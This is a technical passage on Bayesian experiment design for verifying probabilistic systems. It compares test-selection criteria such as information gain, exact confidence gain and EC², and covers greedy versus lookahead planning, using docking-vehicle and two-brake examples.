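For the vehicle, a retry provides more information than a docking attempt about both the parameters and the answer. A retry provides 0.197 bits about the parameters and 0.059 bits about the answer, while a docking attempt provides 0.082 and 0.019 bits.

Cheng, Huan and Pan (2026), in *Variational Goal-Oriented Optimal Experimental Design for Mixed-Distribution Quantities of Interest*, explain why a test can never give more information about the answer than about the parameters. The parameters determine the answer, so whatever a test reveals about the answer it also reveals about the parameters. When different parameter values lead to the same answer, a test may distinguish between those values, which gives information about the parameters but not about the answer.

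A parameter with no influence on the property is the extreme case. In the experimental model of Polgreen and colleagues, the property holds when $\theta_1$ lies in $[0.369, 0.75]$, whatever $\theta_2$ is. With uniform priors, one observation of either parameter provides 0.279 bits about the parameters. After ten observations of $\theta_1$, seven of them successes, another provides only 0.057 bits, while a first observation of $\theta_2$ still provides 0.279. A tester who maximises information about the parameters will therefore switch to $\theta_2$ and end up using roughly half of the tests on it.

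The information about the answer is exactly zero for $\theta_2$ at every stage. A result about $\theta_2$ leaves the belief about $\theta_1$ unchanged, so $C_{a,y}=C$ for every $y$. For $\theta_1$ it is 0.006 bits at the start and 0.022 bits after the ten observations. (This assumes that the beliefs about the two parameters are independent. If the tester thinks that a high $\theta_2$ makes a high $\theta_1$ more likely, testing $\theta_2$ does provide some information about the answer.)

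The same problem comes up in engineering. In a flow-channel example from *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2026), sensors placed to estimate the inflow parameters precisely barely reduce uncertainty in the prediction at a point downstream, while sensors placed along the path to that point reduce it considerably. Go, Qian and Yoon (2026), in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, optimise experiments directly for a decision and prove that parameter directions irrelevant to the decision do not affect the search. They also find that far more designs are close to optimal for the decision than one would expect from the information the designs give about the parameters.

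In *Data-driven Property Verification of Grey-box Systems by Bayesian Experiment Design*, Haesaert, Van den Hof and Abate (2015) compared two ways of choosing the input signal for an experiment on a partly known dynamical system. The property to verify was that the system's output stays between −0.5 and 0.5 for four time steps. One signal was chosen to help reach a correct verdict on this property. The other was chosen to make the posterior on all parameters as compact as possible, which in a linear model with Gaussian noise amounts to maximising $I_\theta$. The first signal gave a higher expected probability of a correct verdict for all eight prior means they tried. It helped most when the prior left the verdict open, and made little difference when the prior mean was far from the edge of the feasible set.

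A third target, between the full parameter vector and the yes-or-no answer, is the value of the probability that the property puts a limit on. For the vehicle, this is the collision probability $x$. Cheng and colleagues work with a similar quantity, the fraction of time a ship spends rolled beyond a set angle. Information about this fraction has two parts: whether the ship exceeds the angle at all, and for how long if it does. A tester who expects the vehicle's limit of 0.05 to change later might prefer to learn about $x$, since the data would also help with the new limit.

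### Counting wrong verdicts

A tester who has to give a verdict now will say that the property holds if $C\ge 0.5$ and that it fails otherwise. That best guess is wrong with probability $\min(C,1-C)$. The predicted confidence gain measures how much further from 0.5 the confidence is predicted to be after one more observation. In its exact version, the tester works out $C$ for each possible result and then averages the distances:

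$$G(a)=\sum_y \Pr(y\mid D,a)\,\bigl|0.5-C_{a,y}\bigr|-\bigl|0.5-C\bigr|.$$

Since $|0.5-C| = 0.5-\min(C,1-C)$, this is the same as

$$G(a)=\min(C,1-C)-\sum_y \Pr(y\mid D,a)\,\min(C_{a,y},1-C_{a,y}).$$

The exact gain is the expected fall in the probability that the best guess is wrong. Haesaert and colleagues reach the same criterion by assigning a value of 1 to a correct verdict and 0 to a wrong one, then looking for the experiment with the highest expected value of $\max(C,1-C)$. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, derives the criterion for any choice among finitely many answers and proves that the gain is never negative. The proof is that the tester can always ignore the new result and keep the old verdict, so having the result can't make the best guess worse on average.

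A further rearrangement shows where the gain comes from. Suppose the current verdict is "holds". Because the $C_{a,y}$ average to $C$, all results that leave the verdict in place drop out of the sum, and

$$G(a)=\sum_{y:\;C_{a,y}<0.5}\Pr(y\mid D,a)\,(1-2C_{a,y}).$$

If the current verdict is "fails", the sum runs over results with $C_{a,y}>0.5$ and the last factor is $2C_{a,y}-1$. Either way, an observation has a positive exact gain only if at least one of its results would reverse the verdict.

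The docking vehicle's current verdict is "fails", and all four values of $C$ in the table are below 0.5. The exact gain is therefore zero for both the docking attempt and the retry, even though a retry without a collision brings $C$ to 0.497.

Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014) find similar ties in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*. They pay workers to label items, such as photographs of people who may or may not be adults, and the correct label is whatever the majority of all workers would say. In their example, the beliefs about three items are Beta(3, 1), Beta(2, 2) and Beta(2, 1), and there is money for one more label. The exact gains are 0, 3/16 and 0, so only the second item, which has one vote each way so far, is worth another label.

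They also use the example to explain why the calculation needs a belief about the true majority shares. If the shares are fixed instead of averaged over, the second item is the better choice for some values and the third for others, so no choice is best for every value.

Sometimes all of an observation's value comes from an unlikely result. Suppose the requirement is that a retry collides with probability at most 0.02, and the tester has seen 49 retries without a collision. Starting from a uniform prior, the belief is Beta(1, 50) and $C$ is 0.64. Another safe retry would raise $C$ only slightly, to 0.643. A collision has a predicted probability of 1/51, but it would lower $C$ to 0.27 and reverse the verdict. The exact gain is $(1-0.543)/51\approx0.009$.

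*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) describes the same pattern in economic terms. In most of its examples, a little more information is worth nothing to someone already confident in a decision, because the updated beliefs stay too close to the old ones to reverse it. The exception is a rare signal strong enough to reverse the decision on its own.

### Adding the expected counts first

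Polgreen and colleagues define the predicted confidence gain with a shortcut. Instead of computing $C$ once for each result, they compute it once for an average result. If the belief about $\theta$ is Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ with mean $m=\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, one observation is expected to add $m$ successes and $1-m$ failures. They add these fractional counts to the prior,

$$\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)\;\longrightarrow\;\text{Beta}(\alpha+m,\ \beta+1-m),$$

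calculate the confidence $C^{\text{pred}}$ under the new distribution, and define the gain as

$$G^{\text{pred}}(a)=\bigl|0.5-C^{\text{pred}}\bigr|-\bigl|0.5-C\bigr|.$$

Adding the expected counts leaves the mean at $m$ and only makes the distribution narrower. In a real test, a success moves the mean up and a failure moves it down. Averaging the counts before calculating $C$ cancels these movements, which are the main way a test can affect the verdict. The shortcut therefore shows only how $C$ would change if the new data agreed exactly with the current estimate.

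### Three worked cases

The differences are easiest to see with one parameter and one observation.

| Belief | Feasible set | $C$ now | $C$ after success | $C$ after failure | Exact gain | Expected-count gain | Information about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | $[0, 0.5]$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.189 bits |
| Beta(1, 1) | $[0, 0.9]$ | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.078 bits |
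| Beta(1, 2) | $[0, 1/3]$ | 0.556 | 0.259 | 0.704 | 0.160 | −0.0075 | 0.131 bits |

With the feasible set $[0,0.5]$, the tester's best initial guess about whether the property holds is wrong half the time. After either result, the best guess is wrong a quarter of the time, so the exact gain is 0.25. Updating on the expected counts, half a success and half a failure, instead gives Beta(1.5, 1.5). This belief is still symmetric around 0.5, so $C^{\text{pred}}$ is 0.5 and the gain calculated from it is zero.

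The shortcut still predicts zero gain even for ten observations, because their expected counts are five successes and five failures. In fact, those observations would cut the expected error probability from 0.5 to 0.12. The shortcut therefore assigns no value to testing when the tester is most uncertain.

With the feasible set $[0,0.9]$, the order is reversed. The verdict is "holds" before the test and after either result, so the exact gain is zero. The error probability rises to 0.19 after a success and falls to 0.01 after a failure, which averages to the original 0.1. The expected-count gain is positive because the mean of 0.5 lies well inside the feasible set, so narrowing the belief around it moves probability away from the region above 0.9 and brings $C^{\text{pred}}$ to 0.948. This differs from the expected value of $C$ after the test, which is still 0.9.

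In the last case, the belief's mean is exactly at the edge of the feasible set. Narrowing the belief around that point lowers $C^{\text{pred}}$ from 0.556 to 0.548, closer to 0.5, which makes the gain slightly negative. The exact calculation gives a gain of 0.160, because a success has a predicted probability of one third and would reverse the verdict: $\tfrac13(1-2\cdot0.259)=0.160$.

The information about the answer is positive in all three cases. Entropy falls more steeply near certainty than in the middle, so moving from 0.9 to 0.99 in one direction counts for more than moving from 0.9 to 0.81 in the other. Tuisov shows that information also limits the exact gain from above. If $I$ is the information about the answer in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats), then

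$$G(a)\le\sqrt{I/2}.$$

In the first case the bound is 0.256, just above the actual gain of 0.25. In the second the bound is 0.164, but the gain is zero. A test that gives little information about the answer therefore has little value for the verdict, but a more informative test may also have little value.

### The irrelevant parameter again

A negative score can cause a criterion to reject a useful test in favour of a useless one that scores zero. The table shows the scores from all four criteria for the model with $\theta_1$ and the irrelevant $\theta_2$, first with uniform priors on both and then after seven successes in ten observations of $\theta_1$.

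| Belief about $\theta_1$ | Parameter observed next | Information about the parameters | Information about the answer | Exact gain | Expected-count gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | $\theta_1$ | 0.279 bits | 0.006 bits | 0 | −0.088 |
| Beta(1, 1) | $\theta_2$ | 0.279 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beta(8, 4) | $\theta_1$ | 0.057 bits | 0.022 bits | 0 | 0.013 |
| Beta(8, 4) | $\theta_2$ | 0.279 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

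At the start, $C$ is 0.381. Adding the expected counts from one observation raises $C^{\text{pred}}$ to 0.469, which counts as a loss because it is closer to 0.5. A tester who picks the single observation with the highest expected-count gain would therefore start with $\theta_2$, the parameter that cannot affect the verdict. Data on $\theta_2$ change neither score, so the tester would keep observing it until the budget ran out.

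Polgreen and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem in practice because they add the expected counts for a whole trace rather than a single transition. With two expected observations of $\theta_1$, the gain is still −0.083. With four, the belief narrows enough around 0.5 to bring $C^{\text{pred}}$ to 0.631, and the gain becomes 0.012. So the ranking of two strategies can depend on trace length, even if the proportions of useful and useless observations stay the same.

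*On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) sets out minimal requirements for such a measure. As Huan and colleagues summarise them, a valid measure is a real number, is zero for an experiment whose result doesn't depend on the parameters, and never ranks one experiment below another if adding random noise to the first experiment's data could reproduce the second's. Any experiment can reproduce an uninformative one in this way, so a valid measure can't be negative. The exact gain and both kinds of expected information gain meet this condition, but the expected-count gain doesn't because it can be negative.

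In both situations, no single result for $\theta_1$ reverses the verdict, so the exact gain is zero for $\theta_1$ as well as $\theta_2$. Only the information about the answer ranks $\theta_1$ first in both. Such ties are more serious when the tester applies the rule repeatedly, because several results together may reverse a verdict that no single one could.

### When the two errors differ in cost

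The 0.5 in the predicted confidence gain reflects the assumption that a wrong "holds" and a wrong "fails" are equally bad, but for a safety property they rarely are. If certifying an unsafe system is 19 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the tester should certify only if $C$ is at least 0.95.

This changes the second worked case. With $C=0.9$ the tester now rejects, at an expected loss of 0.9 (taking the loss from rejecting a safe system as 1). After a success, $C$ falls to 0.81 and the tester still rejects, at an expected loss of 0.81. After a failure, $C$ rises to 0.99 and the tester certifies, at an expected loss of $0.01\times19=0.19$. The average is 0.5, so the observation that had an exact gain of zero now reduces the expected loss by 0.4, or nearly half.

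The information about the answer remains 0.078 bits however serious the errors are. Tuisov proves that, when some errors are worse than others, choosing tests by information can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best available value. In the example behind the proof, one test reveals the outcome of a fair coin flip that hardly matters, and another answers a less uncertain question that matters a great deal. Choosing by information selects the coin-flip test because it provides more information.

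Information gain exactly matches the value of a test in one kind of task, where the tester must report $C$ itself and is scored by the logarithm of the probability the report gave to the true answer. The expected improvement in that score from running the test equals the information the test is expected to give about the answer. Many verification projects are closer to this task than to giving an immediate verdict, because other people will read the reported confidence and apply their own thresholds.

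### What each criterion costs to compute

The information about the parameters is the cheapest and doesn't require the feasible set. For a Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ belief with whole-number counts and $n=\alpha+\beta$, the average entropy has a closed form in terms of the sums $S_k=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k$:

$$\mathbb{E}[h(\theta)]=\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[\frac{\alpha}{n}(S_n-S_\alpha)+\frac{\beta}{n}(S_n-S_\beta)\right].$$

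The result is useful even to a tester who cares only about the verdict, because an observation never gives more information about the verdict than about the parameters. The bound $\sqrt{I/2}$ therefore still holds when $I$ is replaced by the information about the parameters. After about 100 observations of a parameter, one more gives roughly 0.005 nats about it, so that observation can lower the expected error probability by at most about 0.05, wherever the edge of the feasible set lies.

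Computing either the exact gain or the information about the answer requires $C_{a,y}$ for every possible result of every action. Huan and colleagues warn that information about a function of the parameters is generally harder to compute than information about the parameters themselves, because the function's probability density has no simple expression. This difficulty largely disappears for a yes-or-no answer, because the single number $C$ specifies its distribution, but sampling error remains. With 10,000 posterior draws, this error is up to about 0.005, which is too large to distinguish a gain of 0.009 from zero if the tester draws a new sample for each result.

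The remedy is to reuse one sample. The tester draws $\theta^{(1)},\dots,\theta^{(N)}$ from the current posterior, checks once whether each draw lies in the feasible set, and reweights the draws by the probability they give to each result:

$$\hat C_{a,y}=\frac{\sum_i \Pr(y\mid\theta^{(i)},a)\,\mathbf 1[\theta^{(i)}\in\Theta_\varphi]}{\sum_i \Pr(y\mid\theta^{(i)},a)}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The average weight estimates the predicted probability of the result. With these estimates, the future confidences average exactly to the estimated present confidence, so sampling error cannot produce a negative gain. The slow step, checking the feasible set, runs $N$ times in total, however many actions there are.

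For a single observation, the expected-count shortcut needs one confidence calculation instead of two. It saves more as the batch grows. Ten observations of each of two parameters can produce $11^2=121$ combinations of counts, and ten of each of five parameters can produce 161,051, but the shortcut still needs only one calculation. A tester can also simulate a few hundred possible batches and average the results, which takes more computation than the shortcut but accounts for how the mean moves with the data.

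### Choosing a criterion

Valuing an observation by the information it gives about the parameters is sensible if the property isn't fixed yet, or if the same model will be used for many properties. This measure also works while parameter synthesis is still running. Once the property is fixed and the feasible set is available, its main weakness is that it directs tests to parameters that don't matter for that property.

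The exact gain suits the last observation before a verdict, especially in the version that weights wrong verdicts unequally, because it measures what the tester then wants to reduce. Earlier, the exact gain is often zero for every action, and the information about the answer is a better default. This information measure needs the same calculations, ignores what a test reveals about irrelevant parameters, and still distinguishes between tests that cannot reverse the verdict on their own. For the docking vehicle, it scores the retry about three times as high as the docking attempt, while the exact gain scores them equally.

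The expected-count gain also ranks the retry first for the vehicle, at 0.027 against 0.010. Using this gain to compare long batches is defensible when simulating their results would take too long and the current estimate is clearly on one side of the limit. A tester should check any score of zero or less against the exact gain or the information about the answer before ruling out a test.

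## When choosing one step at a time fails

A tester who chooses one step at a time scores each available action by the value of its next result, takes the action with the highest score, updates their beliefs and repeats. This greedy choice is optimal for the last test in the budget. Before that, it can fail when the useful test is several moves away, when two tests are useful only together, or when no single result is strong enough to reverse the verdict. A better score can often correct for weak single results, but no score based only on the next result can account for a useful test that is several moves away.

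### A useful test several moves away

Suppose the docking vehicle can also reverse into the misaligned position deliberately, and that this manoeuvre always succeeds. The tester has the beliefs from the first five runs and two steps left, and resetting the vehicle doesn't use up a step. The manoeuvre reveals nothing about either parameter, so it scores zero on every criterion, while a docking attempt yields 0.019 bits about the answer. The greedy tester therefore tries to dock, and can retry only after a miss, which has a predicted probability of one in four. Averaged over hits and misses, these two steps yield 0.049 bits, whereas reversing into position and then retrying yields 0.059.

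The loss is modest because misses are fairly common. If the only way to reach a retry were to make five moves with known outcomes, a greedy tester would never take the first of them while it had anything else to measure. If it had nothing else to measure, all scores would be zero and its choice would depend on the order in which the software lists the actions.

Polgreen and colleagues score whole traces, so a strategy gets credit for reaching the retry if the trace is long enough to include it.

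### Tests that are useful only together

Consider a vehicle with two brakes that grip with unknown probabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. It veers off the road if exactly one of them grips, and the requirement is that this happens with probability at most 0.5 (a lax limit that keeps the arithmetic simple). The probability of veering is $x=\theta_1(1-\theta_2)+(1-\theta_1)\theta_2$, which rearranges to

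$$1-2x=(1-2\theta_1)(1-2\theta_2).$$

The property therefore holds when both parameters are on the same side of 0.5. With uniform priors, $C$ is 0.5. Even a thousand tests of the left brake leave it at 0.5, because the right brake's parameter is still equally likely to be on either side. Testing either brake alone so has an exact gain of zero and gives no information about the answer. But one test of each brake moves $C$ to 0.625 if the results match and to 0.375 if they differ. In both cases, the chance of a wrong best guess falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

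Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, show that choosing one test at a time can take far more tests than necessary. In one instance of their construction, a tester has to find out which of 1,024 classes a system belongs to. One test reveals a hidden bit, and ten others each reveal whether one binary digit of the class number equals that bit. Together, these eleven tests identify the class, but any one of them alone leaves all classes equally likely. The tester can also check the classes one by one. A greedy tester either repeats useless tests forever or checks the classes individually, which takes about 512 tests on average. Golovin and colleagues prove that every greedy rule that depends only on the probabilities of the possible answers fails in this way, including the rules based on the exact gain and on the information about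 the answer.

Sometimes the order of the tests matters too. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) uses a benchmark in which pulling one arm of a slot machine and then another unlocks the highest payoff, and neither pull is informative by itself. If the tester can see the machine's state, as in an MDP, the first pull is a move towards the useful test. The brakes differ because the tester can test either one at any time, and the link between their results comes from the property.

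### No single result can reverse the verdict

The previous section's example with a uniform prior and feasible set $[0, 0.9]$ had an exact gain of zero for one observation. Looking a few observations further ahead changes nothing at first. After $n$ successes in a row the belief is Beta$(n+1, 1)$ and

$$C=0.9^{\,n+1}.$$

This is 0.531 after five successes and 0.478 after six. A single failure among the six leaves $C$ at 0.85, so the verdict changes only if all six tests succeed. Under the uniform prior, six successes in a row have probability 1/7, so the exact gain of six tests is $\tfrac17(1-2\cdot0.478)\approx0.006$. The gain from fewer tests is exactly zero.

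| Number of tests | 1 to 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gain | 0 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.041 |

A tester who stops when the next test has no value by itself would stop immediately and accept a 10% chance of being wrong. But a plan of up to ten tests reduces that chance to 6.6%. The plan needs only 2.9 tests on average, because the tester can stop at the first failure without changing the verdict.

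Economists have long known that the value of information does not always have diminishing returns. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces the observation to Radner and Stiglitz in 1984, and finds that one natural way of measuring the amount of information restores diminishing returns. This is little help to a tester, because a testing budget is counted in tests and not in that measure of information.

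In *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, Frazier and Powell (2010) study how to divide a measurement budget among several alternatives to find the best one. They show that each further measurement adds less value once every alternative has been measured enough. Before that point, it is often better to ignore some alternatives completely than to divide the budget equally, even when nothing distinguishes the alternatives beforehand.

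The same happens in verification. Suppose a property requires both $\theta_1\le0.9$ and $\theta_2\le0.9$, with uniform priors, so that $C$ starts at 0.81. Six tests can reverse the verdict only if all six are successes, and $C$ is then 0.43 however the tester divided them between the parameters. But six successes on one parameter have probability 1/7, while three on each have probability $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac1{16}$. Concentrating the tests on one parameter therefore gives an exact gain of 0.020, compared with 0.009 for an equal split.

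In *Optimal Learning*, Powell and Ryzhov (2018) call the pattern an S-curve because value stays near zero, rises, then levels off. It appears when no single test result could change the current verdict. Powell and Ryzhov say it always arises when a test has only two possible results, but that is too strong. With a uniform prior and feasible set $[0,0.5]$, the first test has an exact gain of 0.25, half of what unlimited testing could achieve.

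Their remedy is to score each test by the best average value it can reach in a batch:

$$\max_{n\ge1}\ \frac{G(n)}{n},$$

where $G(n)$ is the exact gain of $n$ repetitions. For the feasible set $[0,0.9]$ the best batch has ten tests, with an average gain of 0.0034 each. This assumes the budget can cover such a batch. With only five tests left the true value is still zero, and Powell and Ryzhov suggest replacing the best batch size with one tuned to the budget.

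### How far ahead the tester has to look

Murjani and Patel directly measured the effect of lookahead in regular decision processes, where the next observation depends on the past through a hidden memory with finitely many states. The tester must find out which of two fully specified candidate models is right. Each experiment is a fixed sequence of actions, scored by its expected information gain about which model is right. Greedy design extends the sequence one action at a time, while exhaustive design compares all sequences of a given length.

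They used four small simulated environments:

- In the T-maze, one candidate remembers a cue from the first step and the other does not. Only running to the end of the corridor shows the difference.
- In Rotating MAB, the payoff probabilities of a slot machine's arms rotate after every reward.
- Cheat MAB is the slot machine with the unlocking sequence.
- In Rotating Maze, the directions of movement turn after every three moves.

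In all four, the information gain of the first action was exactly zero, because the two candidates predict the same first observation whatever the tester does. The table gives each design's probability of producing a history to which the candidates assign different probabilities.

| Environment | Greedy | Greedy, actions listed in reverse | Exhaustive | Lookahead of exhaustive design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
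| T-maze | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2 actions |
| Rotating MAB | 50% | 25% | 75% | 2 actions |
| Cheat MAB | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3 actions |
| Rotating Maze | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4 actions |

Murjani and Patel count exhaustive design as successful in all four environments and greedy design in only two, the T-maze and Rotating MAB. Even in Rotating MAB, greedy design reached at most two thirds of the exhaustive figure. In Rotating Maze, its result depended entirely on how it broke ties, and in Cheat MAB it failed under both orderings.

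They isolated the effect of distance by building corridors in which the decisive action is available only in the last room. In a corridor of depth $d$, exhaustive design always found the experiment with a lookahead of $d$ and never with a shorter one. For fixed action sequences this follows from the definitions, so the runs mainly confirm that the program works. The practical difficulty is that the computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the lookahead. With two actions and two observations, there are $4^8=65{,}536$ possible histories at depth eight. Their algorithm PEC finds the required lookahead beforehand, in time proportional to the product of the two models' sizes, but does not reduce the computation needed for the search itself.

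They then compared designed experiments with uniformly random actions, scoring each by the mean base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor over ten repetitions. The Bayes factor is the factor by which the data multiply the odds in favour of the true model.

| Corridor depth | Random, 5 runs | Designed, 5 runs | Random, 25 runs | Designed, 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.51 | 3.01 | 8.49 | 15.05 |
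| 4 | 0.57 | 3.01 | 3.43 | 15.05 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 3.01 | 1.51 | 15.05 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 3.01 | 0.39 | 15.05 |

At depth eight, five designed runs multiply the odds by about 1,000, while five random runs typically leave them almost unchanged. The fifty-fold ratio between 3.01 and 0.06 is imprecise because a single lucky run among the fifty random ones would produce the 0.06. Such a run would contribute 0.60, as one designed run does, which averages to 0.06 over ten repetitions. The decline with depth is still clear at both budgets.

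A simple heuristic recovers part of the difference. The tester first moves to a state it already knows how to reach, choosing each such state in turn, and then acts at random. At depth eight this produces a decisive history with probability about 1/8, compared with 1/256 for random actions and 1 for the designed experiment. In the T-maze the heuristic does no better than random actions, because the tester reaches every relevant state anyway and only the choice of action there matters.

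Design brought no benefit in the four original environments. In Rotating MAB, the mean logarithm was 149 for designed data and 162 for random data, a difference smaller than the variation between repetitions. The designed data also covered only 29.5% of the steps in a held-out test set, compared with 100% for random data. In the other three environments, the designed policy chose all actions with equal probability, so it was identical to the random policy. Those three ties provide little evidence about design itself, but they show that random actions are good enough when the decisive sequence has two to four steps and there are only two or three possible actions.

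These systems differ from a parametric MDP, where the tester sees the state and the unknowns are continuous probabilities. The corresponding distance is easier to find in a parametric MDP. It is the smallest number of moves from the start, including the test itself, needed to test a transition that depends on a relevant unknown parameter. Greedy or random testing may do well when that number is one or two, but when it is eight the tester needs a plan for reaching the transition.

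### When greedy choice is provably good

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identify a condition that makes greedy choice nearly optimal. They consider a tester who picks items one at a time and sees the state of each item after picking it. Let $\Delta(e\mid\psi)$ be the expected benefit of picking item $e$ after observations $\psi$. The objective is adaptive submodular if

$$\Delta(e\mid\psi)\ \ge\ \Delta(e\mid\psi')$$

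whenever $\psi'$ contains all the observations in $\psi$ and possibly more. In other words, further observations never make an item more valuable, whatever they turn out to be. One example is placing sensors that may be broken, where the aim is to cover as much area as possible. Each working sensor leaves less new area for the next one to cover.

If, in addition, no item has a negative expected benefit, the greedy policy with $k$ picks achieves at least $1-1/e$, or 63%, of the expected value of the best possible policy with $k$ picks. With twice as many picks, it achieves at least 86% of that value. If sampling error in the scores makes each choice up to 0.005 worse than the best one, ten choices lose at most a further 0.05.

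The exact gain does not meet the condition. For the feasible set $[0,0.9]$, a test is worth nothing at the start, but after five successes it is worth $\tfrac67(1-2\cdot0.478)\approx0.037$. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (Wang and Powell, 2016) proves a similar result for choosing the best of several alternatives by noisy measurement. For every independent normal prior, some observations make a further measurement more valuable. Greedy choice still performed competitively in the paper's simulations, especially early on, and it is optimal for any budget when there are two alternatives.

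A verdict is also a choice between two options, but that optimality result does not apply to it. The result relies on normally distributed measurements, any one of which could in principle be extreme enough to reverse the choice. A yes-or-no outcome changes the belief by a limited amount, so a single one may not be enough to reverse the verdict.

The theorem does not apply when a tester has to run the system from its initial state, even if the objective has diminishing returns. It assumes that every item is available at every step and that picking one reveals its state without changing anything else. In an MDP, an action also moves the system and so determines which tests are possible next. Golovin and Krause say that their condition does not directly address problems where choices alter the underlying state. A simulator that can start in any state removes this obstacle, and the tester can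 treat repeated tests of the same action as separate items, but the objective must still have diminishing returns.

Without the condition, the problem can be intractable. Golovin and Krause construct "treasure hunting" problems in which the states of certain groups of items encode a location, much as the two brakes jointly determine the verdict. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm achieves a constant fraction of the best policy's value on all such problems. This is a worst-case result, and a docking vehicle with two parameters is far from the worst case.

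### Replacing the objective

Another approach is to keep the greedy rule but give it a substitute objective. Golovin and colleagues propose two. The simpler one, EffECXtive, scores a test by the expected fall in $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, where the $p_i$ are the probabilities of the possible answers. For a yes-or-no answer this expression is $2C(1-C)$. Because the expected future value of $C$ equals its present value, the score simplifies to

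$$2C(1-C)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[2C_{\text{next}}(1-C_{\text{next}})\bigr]=2\operatorname{Var}(C_{\text{next}}).$$

A test thus scores above zero whenever its result can change $C$, even if it cannot reverse the verdict. With the feasible set $[0,0.9]$, the first test scores 0.016. For the docking vehicle, a retry scores 0.037 and a docking attempt scores 0.012. The ratio of these scores is nearly the same as the ratio of the information the two tests give about the answer.

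Golovin and colleagues tested EffECXtive on simulated people choosing between lotteries, to identify which of four economic theories generated their choices. Choosing questions greedily by the value of information, the counterpart of the exact gain, did significantly worse than picking them at random. Information gain did better than random, and EffECXtive did better still. Its advantage over information gain disappeared when the theories' parameters were also uncertain, which is closer to verification. The experiment therefore supports avoiding the exact gain early in a budget, but gives little reason to prefer EffECXtive to the information about the answer. Both scores assign no value to a first brake test, because they depend only on $C$.

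The other objective, EC², does give value to testing one brake. It draws an edge between every two hypotheses that give different answers about whether the property holds, weighted by the product of their probabilities. A test result cuts an edge when it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses. Suppose each brake either nearly always grips or nearly always slips, and one test of a brake shows which it does. There are then four equally likely hypotheses, two where the property holds and two where it fails, with four edges between them. Testing the left brake cuts three of the four edges, although it leaves $C$ at 0.5.

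For noisy tests, the hypotheses are complete records of results, grouped by the verdict each leads to. With six tests and the feasible set $[0,0.9]$, there are 64 possible records, and only the record of six successes leads to "fails". The total edge weight is $\tfrac17\cdot\tfrac67=0.122$. A failure on the first test cuts every edge, and a success leaves a total weight of 0.051. The expected reduction is therefore 79%, although the exact gain of the same test is zero.

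EC² is adaptive submodular, and Golovin and colleagues use this to show that its expected cost is at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min})+1$ times the optimum, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. Golovin and Krause describe a weaker, squared logarithmic guarantee for noisy tests. Even the stronger guarantee can be uninformative. In the six-test example, $p_{\min}$ is 1/140 and the factor is 10.9. The best policy stops at the first failure and needs 2.45 tests on average, so the bound is 27 tests, although only six exist.

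The number of records also doubles with every additional test. Building the graph on parameter values avoids this, but *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that noisy results then cannot cut every edge, even after the tester has run every test. EC² also reintroduces the problem of irrelevant parameters. If the braking vehicle also had a horn that either works or doesn't, testing the horn would cut three quarters of the edge weight, as much as testing a brake. The tester should remove parameters that cannot affect the property before drawing the graph.

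None of these scores assigns any value to a move whose outcome is certain. Reversing the docking vehicle into the misaligned position leaves $C$, the beliefs about the parameters and every edge unchanged. The move is valuable only because it makes a retry possible, so a calculation must extend at least to the retry to include that value.

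## Planning several steps ahead as a decision process over beliefs

To account for the full value of a positioning move, the tester can treat the rest of the experiment as an MDP and plan through to its end. This requires known transition probabilities, but some of the system's are unknown, so the tester includes its current belief about them in the state. This gives a Bayes-adaptive MDP. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) traces the idea to work by Bellman and Kalaba in 1959. Reinforcement learning uses it to decide how much reward to give up in order to learn. A tester has no other reward to give up, so it plans only to improve the verdict.

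### States, transitions and rewards

Wijesuriya and Abate build each state from the system's state and the Beta counts of every parameter. After the docking vehicle's first five runs, the counts are (2, 6) for $\theta_1$ and (1, 2) for $\theta_2$. A docking attempt then has two possible results:

$$(\text{approaching};\,2,6;\,1,2)\ \longrightarrow\ \begin{cases}(\text{misaligned};\,3,6;\,1,2) & \text{with probability } 2/8,\\ (\text{docked};\,2,7;\,1,2) & \text{with probability } 6/8.\end{cases}$$

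The probabilities are the posterior means. The outcome probabilities for aborting after a miss are known, so aborting changes the system's state but not the counts. This larger model has no unknown parameters, because uncertainty about the original parameters is now part of the randomness in its transitions.

Using the mean involves no approximation. Averaging $\theta_1$ over the belief gives exactly the predicted probability of a miss, and updating the counts after each attempt keeps this true at later steps. The predicted probability that the next two docking attempts both miss is $\tfrac28\cdot\tfrac39=0.083$. Squaring the current mean would give 0.063, which is too low because a first miss raises the predicted probability of a second.

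The reward for a step is the change in the distance of the confidence from 0.5:

$$r_{t+1}=|0.5-C_{t+1}|-|0.5-C_t|.$$

### Why the rewards add up

Over $T$ steps, every intermediate distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_{t+1}=|0.5-C_T|-|0.5-C_0|.$$

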